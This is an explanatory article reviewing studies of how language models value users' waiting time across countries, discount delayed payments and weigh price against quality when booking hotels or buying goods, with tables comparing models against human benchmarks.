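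Writing the prompt in the first person raised the price for Gemini and DeepSeek and lowered it for the other four models. GPT-4o's price was about three times DeepSeek's in the original prompt, but in the first person it fell to €2.49, below DeepSeek's €4.41. Reasoning before answering lowered all six prices, from €11.09 to €10.50 for Claude and from €7.95 to €0.55 for Mixtral. It also made most of the models less likely to refuse free money, and DeepSeek and Mixtral less likely to refuse round sums, but their limits became less sharp.

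Some rewording ought to change the price. A patient who needs a doctor may have more to lose from a delay than someone getting a haircut, and most models had a higher price for the doctor's appointment, though Claude's fell from €11.09 to €7.95. There is less reason for gender to matter, but Gemini priced an hour of a man's time at €0.76 and an hour of a woman's at €0.30. For most of the other models, mentioning a gender at all changed the price more than switching from one gender to the other.

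Cedro and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each price with the bootstrap, which resamples the model's answers and refits the curve 2,000 times. Claude's price of €11.09 has a standard deviation of only €0.70 by this method, but the first-person prompt lowered the price by about six standard deviations, to €6.74. The bootstrap measures only the chance variation in answers to one fixed prompt, and real users word their prompts in different ways. While fixing their code, the researchers also found a case where a single blank space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no at temperature 0.

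### The same hour in 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, reports a similar test of five newer models. The researchers added the user's country to the waiting prompt, covering all 193 member states of the United Nations. They asked only about a 60-minute wait, with payments from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents. They ran each question five times at temperature 0, then repeated everything with two paraphrased prompts.

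The average price of an hour across the five models and three prompts was $12.2 in Europe, $9.3 in North America, $9.2 in Oceania, $8.8 in Asia, $8.7 in South America and $7.5 in Africa. Every model's average was highest in Europe. Four models had their lowest average in Africa, and Mistral Large 3 had its lowest in South America.

He and colleagues then fitted straight lines to see how well three national figures predict each model's prices: gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for local prices; mean income or consumption per day; and a patience score from surveys in which people choose between sooner and later payments. The R² of a fit is the share of the variation between countries that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

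| Model | Price in Africa | Price in Europe | R², GDP per person | R², mean income | R², patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Prices from GLM and DeepSeek followed mean income closely and were the least affected by paraphrasing. Prices from the other three models were much less predictable. GPT-5.4 Mini's prices hardly varied between countries under the first prompt but did under the other two.

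Mean income looks like the best predictor overall, but each column covers a different set of countries. He and colleagues repeated the fits on 83 countries that have all three figures and report that the patterns didn't change. But in those 83 countries, income predicts better than GDP only for GLM and DeepSeek. The two tie for GPT-5.4 Mini, and GDP predicts better for Claude Haiku and Mistral.

The weak fit to patience is unsurprising, because a person can be willing to wait a year for a larger payment and still dislike an hour in a waiting room.

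### What the $25 cap does to the averages

The averages for Claude Haiku and Mistral depend partly on the range of payments, because any estimated price above $25 was recorded as $25. Under the third prompt, both models refused nearly everything, so the recorded price was $25 for all 193 countries in Mistral's case and for most of them in Claude Haiku's.

Suppose a model's price for some country is $10 under the first prompt and $14 under the second, and it refuses every payment under the third. The refusal is recorded as $25, the highest payment offered, so the average is (10 + 14 + 25) ÷ 3 = $16.3. If the highest payment had been $50 and the model had refused that too, the same behaviour would have given an average of $24.7. Mistral's $16.5 for Africa therefore can't be taken as the sum it would accept.

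The bottom of the range causes a similar problem. GLM's average for Africa is $1.1, almost the lowest value possible. Its true limits there may be well below that, in which case the gap between Africa and Europe is wider than the table shows.

He and colleagues chose $25 after a trial with ten countries, in which most models, with the exception of Claude Haiku, already accepted most payments at $20. A second trial compared six ways of spacing the payments for users in Afghanistan and Switzerland. Claude Haiku's price for Switzerland was above $25 in all six. Mistral's price for Afghanistan ranged from $12.3 to over $25 depending on the spacing. Under the spacing the researchers adopted, it was higher than Mistral's price for Switzerland.

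The cap also distorts the comparison with GDP. For each continent, He and colleagues counted the countries where a model's price was above the line fitted to GDP. Under the third prompt, Claude Haiku gave a price of $25 for almost every country, so its line was nearly flat, and 98% of African countries were above it, some perhaps by only a few cents.

The results for GLM and DeepSeek are less exposed to this problem. Both gave all 12 South American countries a lower price than GDP predicts. Averaged across the five models, 24% of South American countries and 28% of Asian ones had a price above the GDP prediction, compared with 53% in Africa and 52% in Europe. African users therefore had the lowest prices in dollars, but users in Asia and South America more often had a price below what their country's GDP predicts.

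### What people's time is worth

Neither Antwerp study collected human answers, so neither can show whether €0.20 or €11.09 is closer to what users want. *Inferring Willingness to Pay from Subjective Choices* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human benchmarks, but for travel bookings, which a later section covers. The closest human evidence on an hour's delay comes from transport economics, where researchers estimate how much people pay to save travel time.

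He and colleagues cite *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) as finding strong agreement between models and people on this value. The paper reuses a task from an American study published in 2001, in which drivers ranked 13 versions of a trip that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. For example, one version took 40 minutes and was free, and another took 10 minutes and cost $4. In an early version of the paper, Yan, Liu and Yin gave the task to GPT-4o, along with an hourly wage, a few personal details and the purpose of the trip.

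A statistical model then estimates how much each extra minute and each extra dollar lowers a route in the ranking. Dividing the first number by the second gives the value of time. For GPT-4o, an extra minute counted against a route as much as an extra 13.2 cents in tolls, on average, which makes an hour worth 60 × $0.132 = $7.92. The human estimates from the same task, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56.

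The agreement is more limited than it looks. Yan and colleagues note that the 2001 study put a lower value on time than most human research does. Their results also depend heavily on the tolls. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, their equations give about $8 an hour with the original tolls and about $43 when the tolls are roughly seven times as high. So $7.92 is clearly not a fixed price that GPT-4o applies to an hour, though they report that estimates for people also rise when the options cost more. The Antwerp prompts avoid this problem by offering one payment at a time.

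GPT-4o's value of time also rose less with income than people's does. When the stated wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the model's value of time rose only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. The abstract of the December 2025 revision, which covers three models, is more cautious than the summary by He and colleagues. Yan and colleagues write there that only some of the models come close to the human average, and that researchers should check the size of a model's trade-offs before using it in place of travellers.

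People's decisions with their own money point to a higher value. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with the ride-hailing company Lyft that randomly varied customers' waiting times and fares. Based on more than 14 million observations, it estimates that an hour was worth about $19, roughly the median wage after tax. The US transport department values an hour of personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly earnings, or about $14 according to the public broadcaster WOSU (2020).

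Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's €11.09 is below both figures. But Lyft customers are trying to get somewhere, and their average wait was about three minutes, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*. People probably put a lower price per minute on an hour's wait indoors on a free day. Circumstances mattered within the Lyft data too, where time was worth 50% more in rush hour than outside it.

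Wages are a rough check on the national prices. Research cited by He and colleagues puts the value of time at around 30% of the gross wage in one European review, and at around half of the after-tax wage in low- and middle-income countries. The models' average of $12.2 for Europe would therefore fit a gross wage of about $41 an hour, and their $7.5 for Africa would fit an after-tax wage of about $15 an hour. The European wage is high, but the African one is much further above what most workers there earn.

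If the rules are approximately right, the models on average distinguish too little between the two continents, just as GPT-4o did between a driver earning $15 an hour and one earning $50. GLM and DeepSeek give more plausible prices, which would fit wages of $21 and $22 an hour in Europe and $2.2 and $4.6 in Africa. However, these fractions come mostly from studies of travel time, and a national average hides large differences between people. Asking people in a few of the 193 countries the Antwerp question would be a better test.

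### Accuracy or unfair treatment

He and colleagues don't take a side on whether an assistant should value an hour differently in different countries. They say some difference is reasonable because wages, living costs and the actual cost of a delay vary, but they acknowledge that valuing people's time differently could seem unfair.

They describe the payments as compensation and call models with high prices generous, but in this task the model only accepts or declines an offer and doesn't decide how much anyone receives. GLM's prices average $1.1 for users in Africa and $6.3 for users in Europe. If a clinic offers $10 for an hour's wait, the assistant accepts for both users and each gets $10. If the clinic offers $4, the African user waits an hour and gets $4, while the European user doesn't wait and gets nothing. Which of them did better depends on what each would have chosen.

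The best argument for taking national income into account is that a single worldwide price would serve poorer users worse. If that price were $12, an assistant would turn down $10 on behalf of people who earn less than that in a day, many of whom would have wanted the money.

The argument only works if the prices are accurate. There is some reason to trust GLM's and DeepSeek's prices, since income accounts for over 80% of their variation. Claude Haiku's and Mistral's prices lack this support, because these models' answers can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the country. Even for GLM and DeepSeek, something other than GDP must explain the low prices throughout South America. Household income might explain them, but He and colleagues counted the countries above and below the line only for GDP.

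A user's country is also a crude guide to what they earn. The original prompt gives only the user's location, so a Swiss tourist in Zimbabwe would get Zimbabwe's price, and a surgeon in Lagos would get the same price as a street vendor. Other methods are often less fine-grained. The US formula puts one value on everyone's personal travel, whatever they earn. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) does much the same when it adds users' waiting time to the cost of AI agents, pricing it at the mean wage across all occupations. Neither method requires guessing a particular person's earnings, though both will be wrong for many people.

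The greater danger may come from the businesses making the offers. A company that learned the lowest offers GLM accepts could offer $1.50 for an hour's delay in most African countries and about $7 in an average European one, and the assistant would accept both. Users given the lower offer would be paid less, even if they would have held out for more. Cedro and colleagues also worry that a company could word its offer to make the assistant accept as little as possible. They suggest that assistants could show alternatives or ask the user a short question, but the yes-or-no prompt in both studies allows neither.

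## Money now or more money later

When a refund arrives next month, the user's day goes on as usual and only the money is late. Most people would still rather have $50 today than $50 in a month. Economists call this loss of value over time discounting, and researchers usually describe it in people with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A ÷ (1 + k·D)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth today, and k measures impatience. With a k of 0.013, $50 in 30 days is worth

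50 ÷ (1 + 0.013 × 30) = 50 ÷ 1.39 ≈ $36

With a k of 0.0016, $50 in 30 days is worth 50 ÷ 1.048, or about $48 today. Given a choice between that and $40 today, someone with this k would wait, while someone with the higher k would take the $40.

### The Kirby questionnaire

The psychologist Kris Kirby and his colleagues estimate a person's k from 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each question has a k at which the two options are worth the same. For $20 today or $55 in a week, it is

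k = (55 ÷ 20 − 1) ÷ 7 = 0.25

Only someone with a k above 0.25 should take the $20. Other questions have lower cutoffs, and the final score is the k consistent with the most answers.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to four models. Two were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small Alibaba models that anyone can download. The other two appear in the results only as "Claude" and "Gemini". The human figures are averages from Kirby's study of heroin patients and people who didn't use drugs.

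| Respondent | k by default | k as a heroin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Claude | 0.0016 | – |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | – |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 |

By default, the models were five to eight times more patient than the average person in the control group. Three of them have the same k because the scoring can return only a limited set of values, so they may differ more than the table shows.

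The label "default" is slightly misleading because the Qwen models' instructions described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Such a person can afford to wait for money more easily than many people can, so some of the patience may come from that description.

For the persona test, the instructions described a typical patient from Kirby's study: a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was now in outpatient treatment. This raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the difference among real people, where the patients' k was about 1.9 times that of the controls. But even with the persona, the models' k was less than a third of the controls'.

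### Looking for the point where a model switches

Each of the 27 questions shows only whether a respondent prefers the immediate sum or the later one. To find exactly how large the later sum must be for a model to switch to it, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept each question's immediate sum and delay the same and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. They did this only with the Qwen models.

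Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions. The median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and slightly above the human average, and k reached 0.657 on one question. If the model had one underlying level of patience, all these values would be about the same.

Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only eight questions. The researchers interpret missing switching points as extreme impatience, meaning that the model wouldn't wait even for 20 times the money. That can't explain all 19 questions without one, because the model's questionnaire score of 0.0016 means it chose to wait on most of the original questions. On some of those 19, it may have been willing to wait for any sum.

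So neither Qwen model has a stable discount rate that the questionnaire could have measured. Larger models can have a different problem, in that the order of the options affects their choice. In another test, the same team offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the larger sum when it came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the larger sum more than 80% of the time in either order, so their preference for it is less likely to be an order effect.

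### Choosing for a user

In the Kirby test, the model answers as a person with money of their own. For *EconEvals*, a set of tests of economic decision-making, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) instead told 16 models that they were "making a choice for a user". The models chose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, a year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options half the time, and asked the model to explain its choice.

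They then looked for the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. A user who requires 6% a year should take $100 now over $105 in a year, but should wait for $107. The table gives the rate for six of the models.

| Model | All delays | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
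| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

The sum needed to make the model wait a year fell from about $110 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about $106 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newer model also switched more sharply, which makes its rate a better summary of its choices. But newer models don't always have lower rates. The rate for Google's models fell from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The other ten models all had overall rates between 3.8% and 7.5%.

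Adding a user's name to the prompt hardly changed the results. Fish and colleagues tried 36 names on six models, and differences between the models accounted for 98% of the variation in the rates. But adding a name is a mild change, so this result doesn't show that the rates would stay the same under the kinds of rewording that changed the price of an hour's wait several-fold.

EconEvals has no human comparison, but Kirby's average k of 0.013 gives a rough one. Someone with that k would want $139 in a month to give up $100 today. The one-month questions offered at most $105, so this person would always take the money today, as they would at the three longer delays.

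The two tests also give different estimates of how patient the models are. Claude's k of 0.0016 on the questionnaire implies that it values $100 today as much as $104.80 in 30 days. In EconEvals, Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed only about 55 cents extra to wait a month. The tests may have used different versions of Claude. They also gave it different roles, and a model choosing for a user may apply a different standard from a model playing a person.

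### What the human figure represents

The k of 0.013 is an average for one control group on one set of questions about sums under $100, so it can't show how many people resemble the models. Suppose half of a group had a k of 0.002 and the other half a k of 0.024. The average would be 0.013, but the patient half would value $50 in 30 days at $47 and the impatient half at $29. A model with a k of 0.0016 would be far from the average but would closely match the preferences of the patient half.

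Individual people aren't consistent either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of the human research that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A figure based on small sums therefore probably overstates how impatient the same people would be about a pension or a house deposit.

The method matters even more. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) reports that the human studies it used for comparison all put the annual discount rate below 100%. At a k of 0.013, a person would want $575 in a year to give up $100 today, an annual rate of 475%. The hyperbolic formula may not hold over a whole year, but even for a 160-day delay, which the questionnaire includes, the person would want $308. A model with a k of 0.0016 would want $158 in a year, a rate of 58%.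 The model looks very patient compared with Kirby's controls but unremarkable compared with the people in the other studies.

### Why GPT-4 once looked impatient

Goli and Singh reported the opposite of the 2026 results. They found that 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. The models chose between 1,000 "tokens" in one month and a larger number up to three years after that, at annual interest rates from 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the interest rate. GPT-4 responded to the rate but still discounted the future considerably more than people do.

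Part of the conflict may come from the choice of human benchmark. A model with a discount rate of 150% a year, for example, would be impatient compared with the people in the studies Goli and Singh used but patient compared with Kirby's controls. The benchmark can't explain the whole conflict, because the EconEvals rates of 4% to 11% are low by either standard.

Language probably doesn't explain the gap with the newer studies. Goli and Singh used 22 languages, and both models were more patient in languages that can describe the future without a future tense, such as German and Mandarin. English isn't one of them, so comparing only the English results would probably widen the gap.

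The format may have contributed to GPT-4's impatience, since it had to answer as a survey participant paid in tokens and not as an assistant choosing for someone else. But answering without an explanation can't be enough to make a model impatient, because the Qwen models gave one-word answers to the Kirby questionnaire and came out as patient. Goli and Singh also set the earlier payment a month away to avoid the extra impatience that immediate payments tend to cause in people, so that can't explain the result either.

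Reasoning explains some of the difference. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, it became more patient, though still less so than people, and EconEvals prompts every model for its reasoning. The models have changed too. The fall from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet shows that a new model can behave differently on the same prompt, but that fall was under five percentage points, which is small compared with the difference being explained. The most likely explanation is a combination of benchmark, role, reasoning and model. Running the 2023 version of GPT-4 on the EconEvals prompt would have helped to separate their effects.

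### Reasoning can push the rate either way

Not every model shifts towards patience as GPT-4 did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their search for switching points after asking the Qwen models to reason briefly before answering. Qwen3-4B's median k doubled from 0.018 to 0.037, which lowers the value of $50 in 30 days from $32 to $24. The median understates the change, because the model now had a switching point on only 10 questions, down from 26. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, after citing inflation when offered a smaller sum for the same wait. Qwen3-8B's median fell slightly, from 0.057 to 0.046, but it also comes from few questions.

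The written reasoning didn't always match the answer. In the role of a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later sum when it was $925. Its reasoning supported taking the money now both times, in almost the same words.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models made more consistent choices across a range of decisions when they used a built-in thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. But Qwen3-4B's choices about delayed money still weren't sensible in this mode, because it required *less* compensation for longer delays. Qwen3-8B required more, as people do, although it discounted only weakly over short periods.

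The EconEvals models with built-in reasoning weren't consistently more or less patient than those without it, either. GPT-4.1, which lacks it, had a rate of 4.1%, between those of o4-mini (3.9%) and GPT-5 (4.9%), which both have it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, run at a high reasoning setting, was one of the two least patient models.

### A preference or a calculation

A low rate in EconEvals could mean that a model tends to favour the future, or it could come from a financial calculation that has little to do with patience. Someone who can borrow at 5% should prefer $110 in a year to $100 today even if they want to spend the money now. They can borrow $100 to spend now, repay $105 in a year, and keep the remaining $5. On this reading, a rate of 4% to 7% is an estimate of market interest rates.

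The calculation reading fits the larger models better. When the prompt specified the user's own interest rate, the models made the matching choice at least 94% of the time, so they readily drop their default rate when given a better one. Research on risk also supports this reading. Tak and colleagues found that, without other instructions, thinking models choose whatever pays most on average, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports a similar tendency in reasoning models choosing between gambles.

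A calculation still depends on an assumption about the user, which differs between models. All 16 models had the same information, but their rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, on the grounds that the user might need cash for an emergency and that this was the safer choice "in the absence of knowledge regarding your specific financial cushion". Most of the other models would have waited, which assumes that the user has savings to fall back on. If a user hasn't mentioned their finances, either assumption affects the choice in the same way as a preference for money now or later.

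It isn't clear how well models would adjust if the user described their situation without naming a rate. Mazyaki and colleagues highlight two reasoning-focused models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini. Both chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, but they adapted only partly to who the user was and where the user lived.

The assumption can cost users money. Suppose a user owes $100 on a credit card that charges 22% a year, and can have $100 now or $107 in a year. Paying off the card today avoids owing $122 in a year, so waiting for the $107 leaves the user $15 worse off. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's one-year switching point is about $106, so it would usually wait unless it knew about the debt.

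## Price against quality in shopping and booking

The fruit basket and battery choices each involve a trade-off between money and one other value. Two hotel rooms can differ in price, stars, reviews, location and cancellation terms at once, so a single booking doesn't show how much each factor mattered. A researcher can estimate a weight for each factor from a few hundred choices between pairs of rooms, if the differences vary from pair to pair.

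### From choices to weights

The usual method, discrete-choice estimation, assumes that the chooser scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, called its utility. If the weights are 0.5 for each hotel star and −0.02 for each dollar, the chooser would pay up to $25 more for an extra star.

utility = 0.5 × stars − 0.02 × price

A three-star room at $150 then scores 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and a four-star room at $200 scores 2 − 4 = −2. The logit rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

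probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(utility of A − utility of B)))

With a difference of 0.5, the chooser takes the three-star room 62% of the time. If the four-star room cost $175, it would also score −1.5 and the chooser would take each room half the time. The extra star is therefore worth $25. This is the chooser's willingness to pay for a star, and dividing one weight by the other gives it directly:

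0.5 ÷ 0.02 = $25 per star

Estimation runs in the other direction. It starts from the choices and finds the weights that make them most probable.

If both weights doubled, a star would still be worth $25, but the chooser would then take the three-star room 73% of the time. The ratio of the weights therefore shows how someone trades one thing for another, and their size how consistently they choose.

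At temperature 0, a model's answers hardly vary, so the probabilities describe how well the listed features predict its choices across many pairs of rooms. If price alone predicts every choice, the method can't produce a ratio, because always choosing the cheaper room doesn't reveal how much more the model would pay for an extra star.

### Booking a room in New York

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) applied this method to 28 models from eight companies, using 179 real New York hotels priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each model chose one hotel from each of 450 pairs. It saw four versions of each pair, with new prices and slightly different details, and saw each version in both orders. The prompt listed ten features of each hotel, gave no information about the traveller, and asked the model to book one night by answering with only a letter.

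In one task, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen cost $148 and had a review score of 8.0 out of 10, while a four-star hotel in Times Square cost $281 and scored 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the more expensive one.

Kireyev excluded five small models because they picked the hotel listed earlier at least 88% of the time. A booking site could get these models to choose almost any room by listing it at the top. Of the other 23 models, 21 were less likely to book a room as its price rose.

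He described the effect of price in three ways. The linear version counts every dollar the same, and the logarithmic version counts equal percentage changes the same. The third version divides prices into ten bands and estimates each separately, so it assumes no particular shape. The linear and logarithmic versions each fitted ten models better than the other did, and they tied on one. This matters to sellers because $50 off an $800 room attracts a model that fits the linear version as much as $50 off a $100 room does, but it has far less effect on a model that fits the logarithmic version. The band estimates showed that Llama 3.2 3B hardly reacted to price below about $200, and that GPT-5.4 Nano preferred the second-cheapest band to the cheapest, perhaps because a very low price suggests a bad room.

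The logarithmic price weights ran from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B. A price rise of 10% nearly halves the odds that GPT-5.4 books a room, but lowers Qwen's odds by only about 4%. Part of that gap comes from how consistently each model chooses, so Kireyev also calculated willingness to pay for one more point of review score. In the logarithmic version a dollar counts for less on an expensive room, and he therefore fixed the price at $250:

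willingness to pay = (review weight ÷ size of price weight) × $250

Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount a model would pay for one more point ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure was $139. These are rates at a price of $250, so they are more meaningful for small differences. For a tenth of a point, GPT-5.4 would pay about $11 and Phi-4 Mini over $100. The highest rate is 16 times the lowest, compared with 31 times in the linear version, but both versions rank the models almost identically. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini spent $393.

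More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't reliably spend more or less than weaker ones. The company that made a model was also a poor predictor of its spending. For example, GPT-5.4 valued a review point at $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, at $500.

### Hotel chains

Kireyev also estimated how much a brand name affected the models' choices when price, stars, reviews and the main booking terms were equal. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five chains he tested (Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Hyatt and Wyndham) to a comparable independent hotel. GPT-5.4 had the strongest preference, and its odds of booking a Wyndham hotel were about nine times its odds of booking an independent one. Location accounted for some of these preferences. When Kireyev adjusted for neighbourhood, GPT-5.4's ratio fell from nine to about three and a half, and the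 number of models that preferred all five chains fell to seven.

Kireyev found no sign that models from the same company share a taste in hotel brands. The average correlation between their brand weights was 0.08, compared with 0.09 for models from different companies. When Kireyev shuffled the company labels 2,000 times, 48% of the shuffles made same-company models look at least as alike as the real labels did. The test could easily miss a weak shared taste, since it had only 34 same-company pairs and compared just five weights in each.

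### What people pay for the same things

Estimates from published studies of what a review point is worth to people range from $0 to about $61, far below the models' median of $269. Kireyev assembled this range and treats it as a check on plausibility. Some of the studies measure how much hotels raise their prices when reviews improve, rather than how much guests would pay. Nobody has given his tasks to people. Unlike people, the models also spent no money of their own.

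The models' values also depend on the prompt. Kireyev retested six models, once with a sentence saying the booking was for a "value-conscious" client and once with an instruction to reason before answering.

| Model | Original prompt | For a value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $209 | $632 | – |
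| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

Reasoning lowered the value of a review point in all five models tested with it, and brought two of them into the human range. The finding that models overpay for quality therefore applies to models that answer immediately with a letter, without reasoning first.

Masiero and colleagues (2015) provide a closer human comparison, estimating what guests would pay for room features at one Hong Kong hotel. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) built 240 pairs of rooms from the same features and had three models choose one room from each pair for a user. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars (about 7.8 to the US dollar).

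| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models would pay less than people for the view and more for the club and free cancellation. The prompt may have inflated the club's value, because it mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails but described the other features in only a few words each. When the researchers cut that description, the amount Llama would pay for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. They warn that hotels could win bookings by describing a feature at length. But the cut also removed the information that the club serves breakfast, and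 a sensible guest would pay less without knowing that breakfast was included.

### Jam as a treat or a staple

The weights people give to price and quality aren't fixed either. According to a theory by Bordalo and colleagues (2026), a shopper choosing jam first decides what kind of purchase it is by comparing the situation with past ones. Jam looks like a treat (a hedonic purchase) in an organic farm shop and like a staple (a functional one) in a convenience store. The shopper then gives more weight to quality when buying a treat and to price when buying a staple.

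Sun and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the theory, tested three of its predictions on models. They used 100 products, from dish soap to watercolour paints, and five pairs of cues, such as buying a small reward versus making an ordinary purchase.

The theory predicts that a treat cue makes people choose the premium product more often, and all 12 models did so.

It also predicts that the treat cue makes a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. The researchers tested this by raising the premium product's price in steps while keeping its description the same, and then improving the description while keeping the price the same. The test required the models' internal scores, which were available for ten of the 12 models, so with five kinds of cue there were 50 combinations. Both changes went as predicted in 13 combinations, about as many as would be expected by chance.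 In six, both went the wrong way, and in the other 31 only one went as predicted.

The combined results for seven open models supported the third prediction, that cues matter most when a product isn't obviously a treat or a staple. Cues had less effect on clear staples, such as dish soap, and clear treats, such as watercolour paints. Past purchases also affected these models' choices. They chose the premium product 49% of the time when eight practical purchases came before the question, and 74% of the time when eight treats did.

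A cue can change choices by adding a flat bonus to the premium product's score, leaving the weights on price and quality unchanged. In the hotel example, adding 0.5 to the four-star room's score makes it more attractive at every price, but each star still adds 0.5 and each dollar still subtracts 0.02. Under the theory, the cue instead makes the buyer care less about each dollar and more about each improvement in quality.

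Even a model that met all three predictions might weigh price against quality differently from people. For example, one chooser might value an extra star at $25 on a work trip and $50 on holiday, and another at $100 and $200. Both double the value on holiday, but the second would pay four times as much for the star. Sun and colleagues based their predictions on theory and earlier shopping experiments and gave none of their questions to people, so their results can show whether a model's choices shift in the predicted direction, but not whether it switches at the same price as people would.

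By default, the models would often choose a premium product, such as a fancy jam for someone who said only that they needed jam. When the prompt said only "I need" and the product's name, the share of premium choices was almost three times closer to the share under treat cues than to the share under practical cues.

### Reading the scores inside the model

Researchers can read an open model's scores for each option directly instead of inferring weights from a long series of choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this with seven open models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. When a model chooses between two options, A and B, at a temperature of 1, the formula that turns its scores into probabilities is the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the gap between the two scores as a difference in utility, which they can read from a single run. For five closed models,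 they estimated this gap from repeated answers.

Their options were investment portfolios, with return and risk in place of quality and price. They fitted this utility:

utility = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

The standard deviation measures how much the return varies, and a positive β means the model dislikes risk. All 12 models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 8% and 25%. With the lowest β, A's utility is about 4.6 and B's is 5.9, so the model should choose B. With the highest β, A's utility is about 3.6 and B's is 0.1, so the model should choose A.

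The rankings were mostly orderly. After correction for the position of the options, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and few rankings were circular (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A). But when two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured the one labelled with a particular letter. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both, also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For two Claude models, the average score on this test was equivalent to about a threefold change in the odds of choosing one over the other. If the same happens with hotels, adding a bad third option could change which of two closely matched good ones a model picks.

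The case for calling the scores preferences depends on the consistency tests, and the models passed only some of those. The match between the scores and the logit rule doesn't show that the scores are preferences, because it would hold equally well if A and B were two answers to an arithmetic problem.

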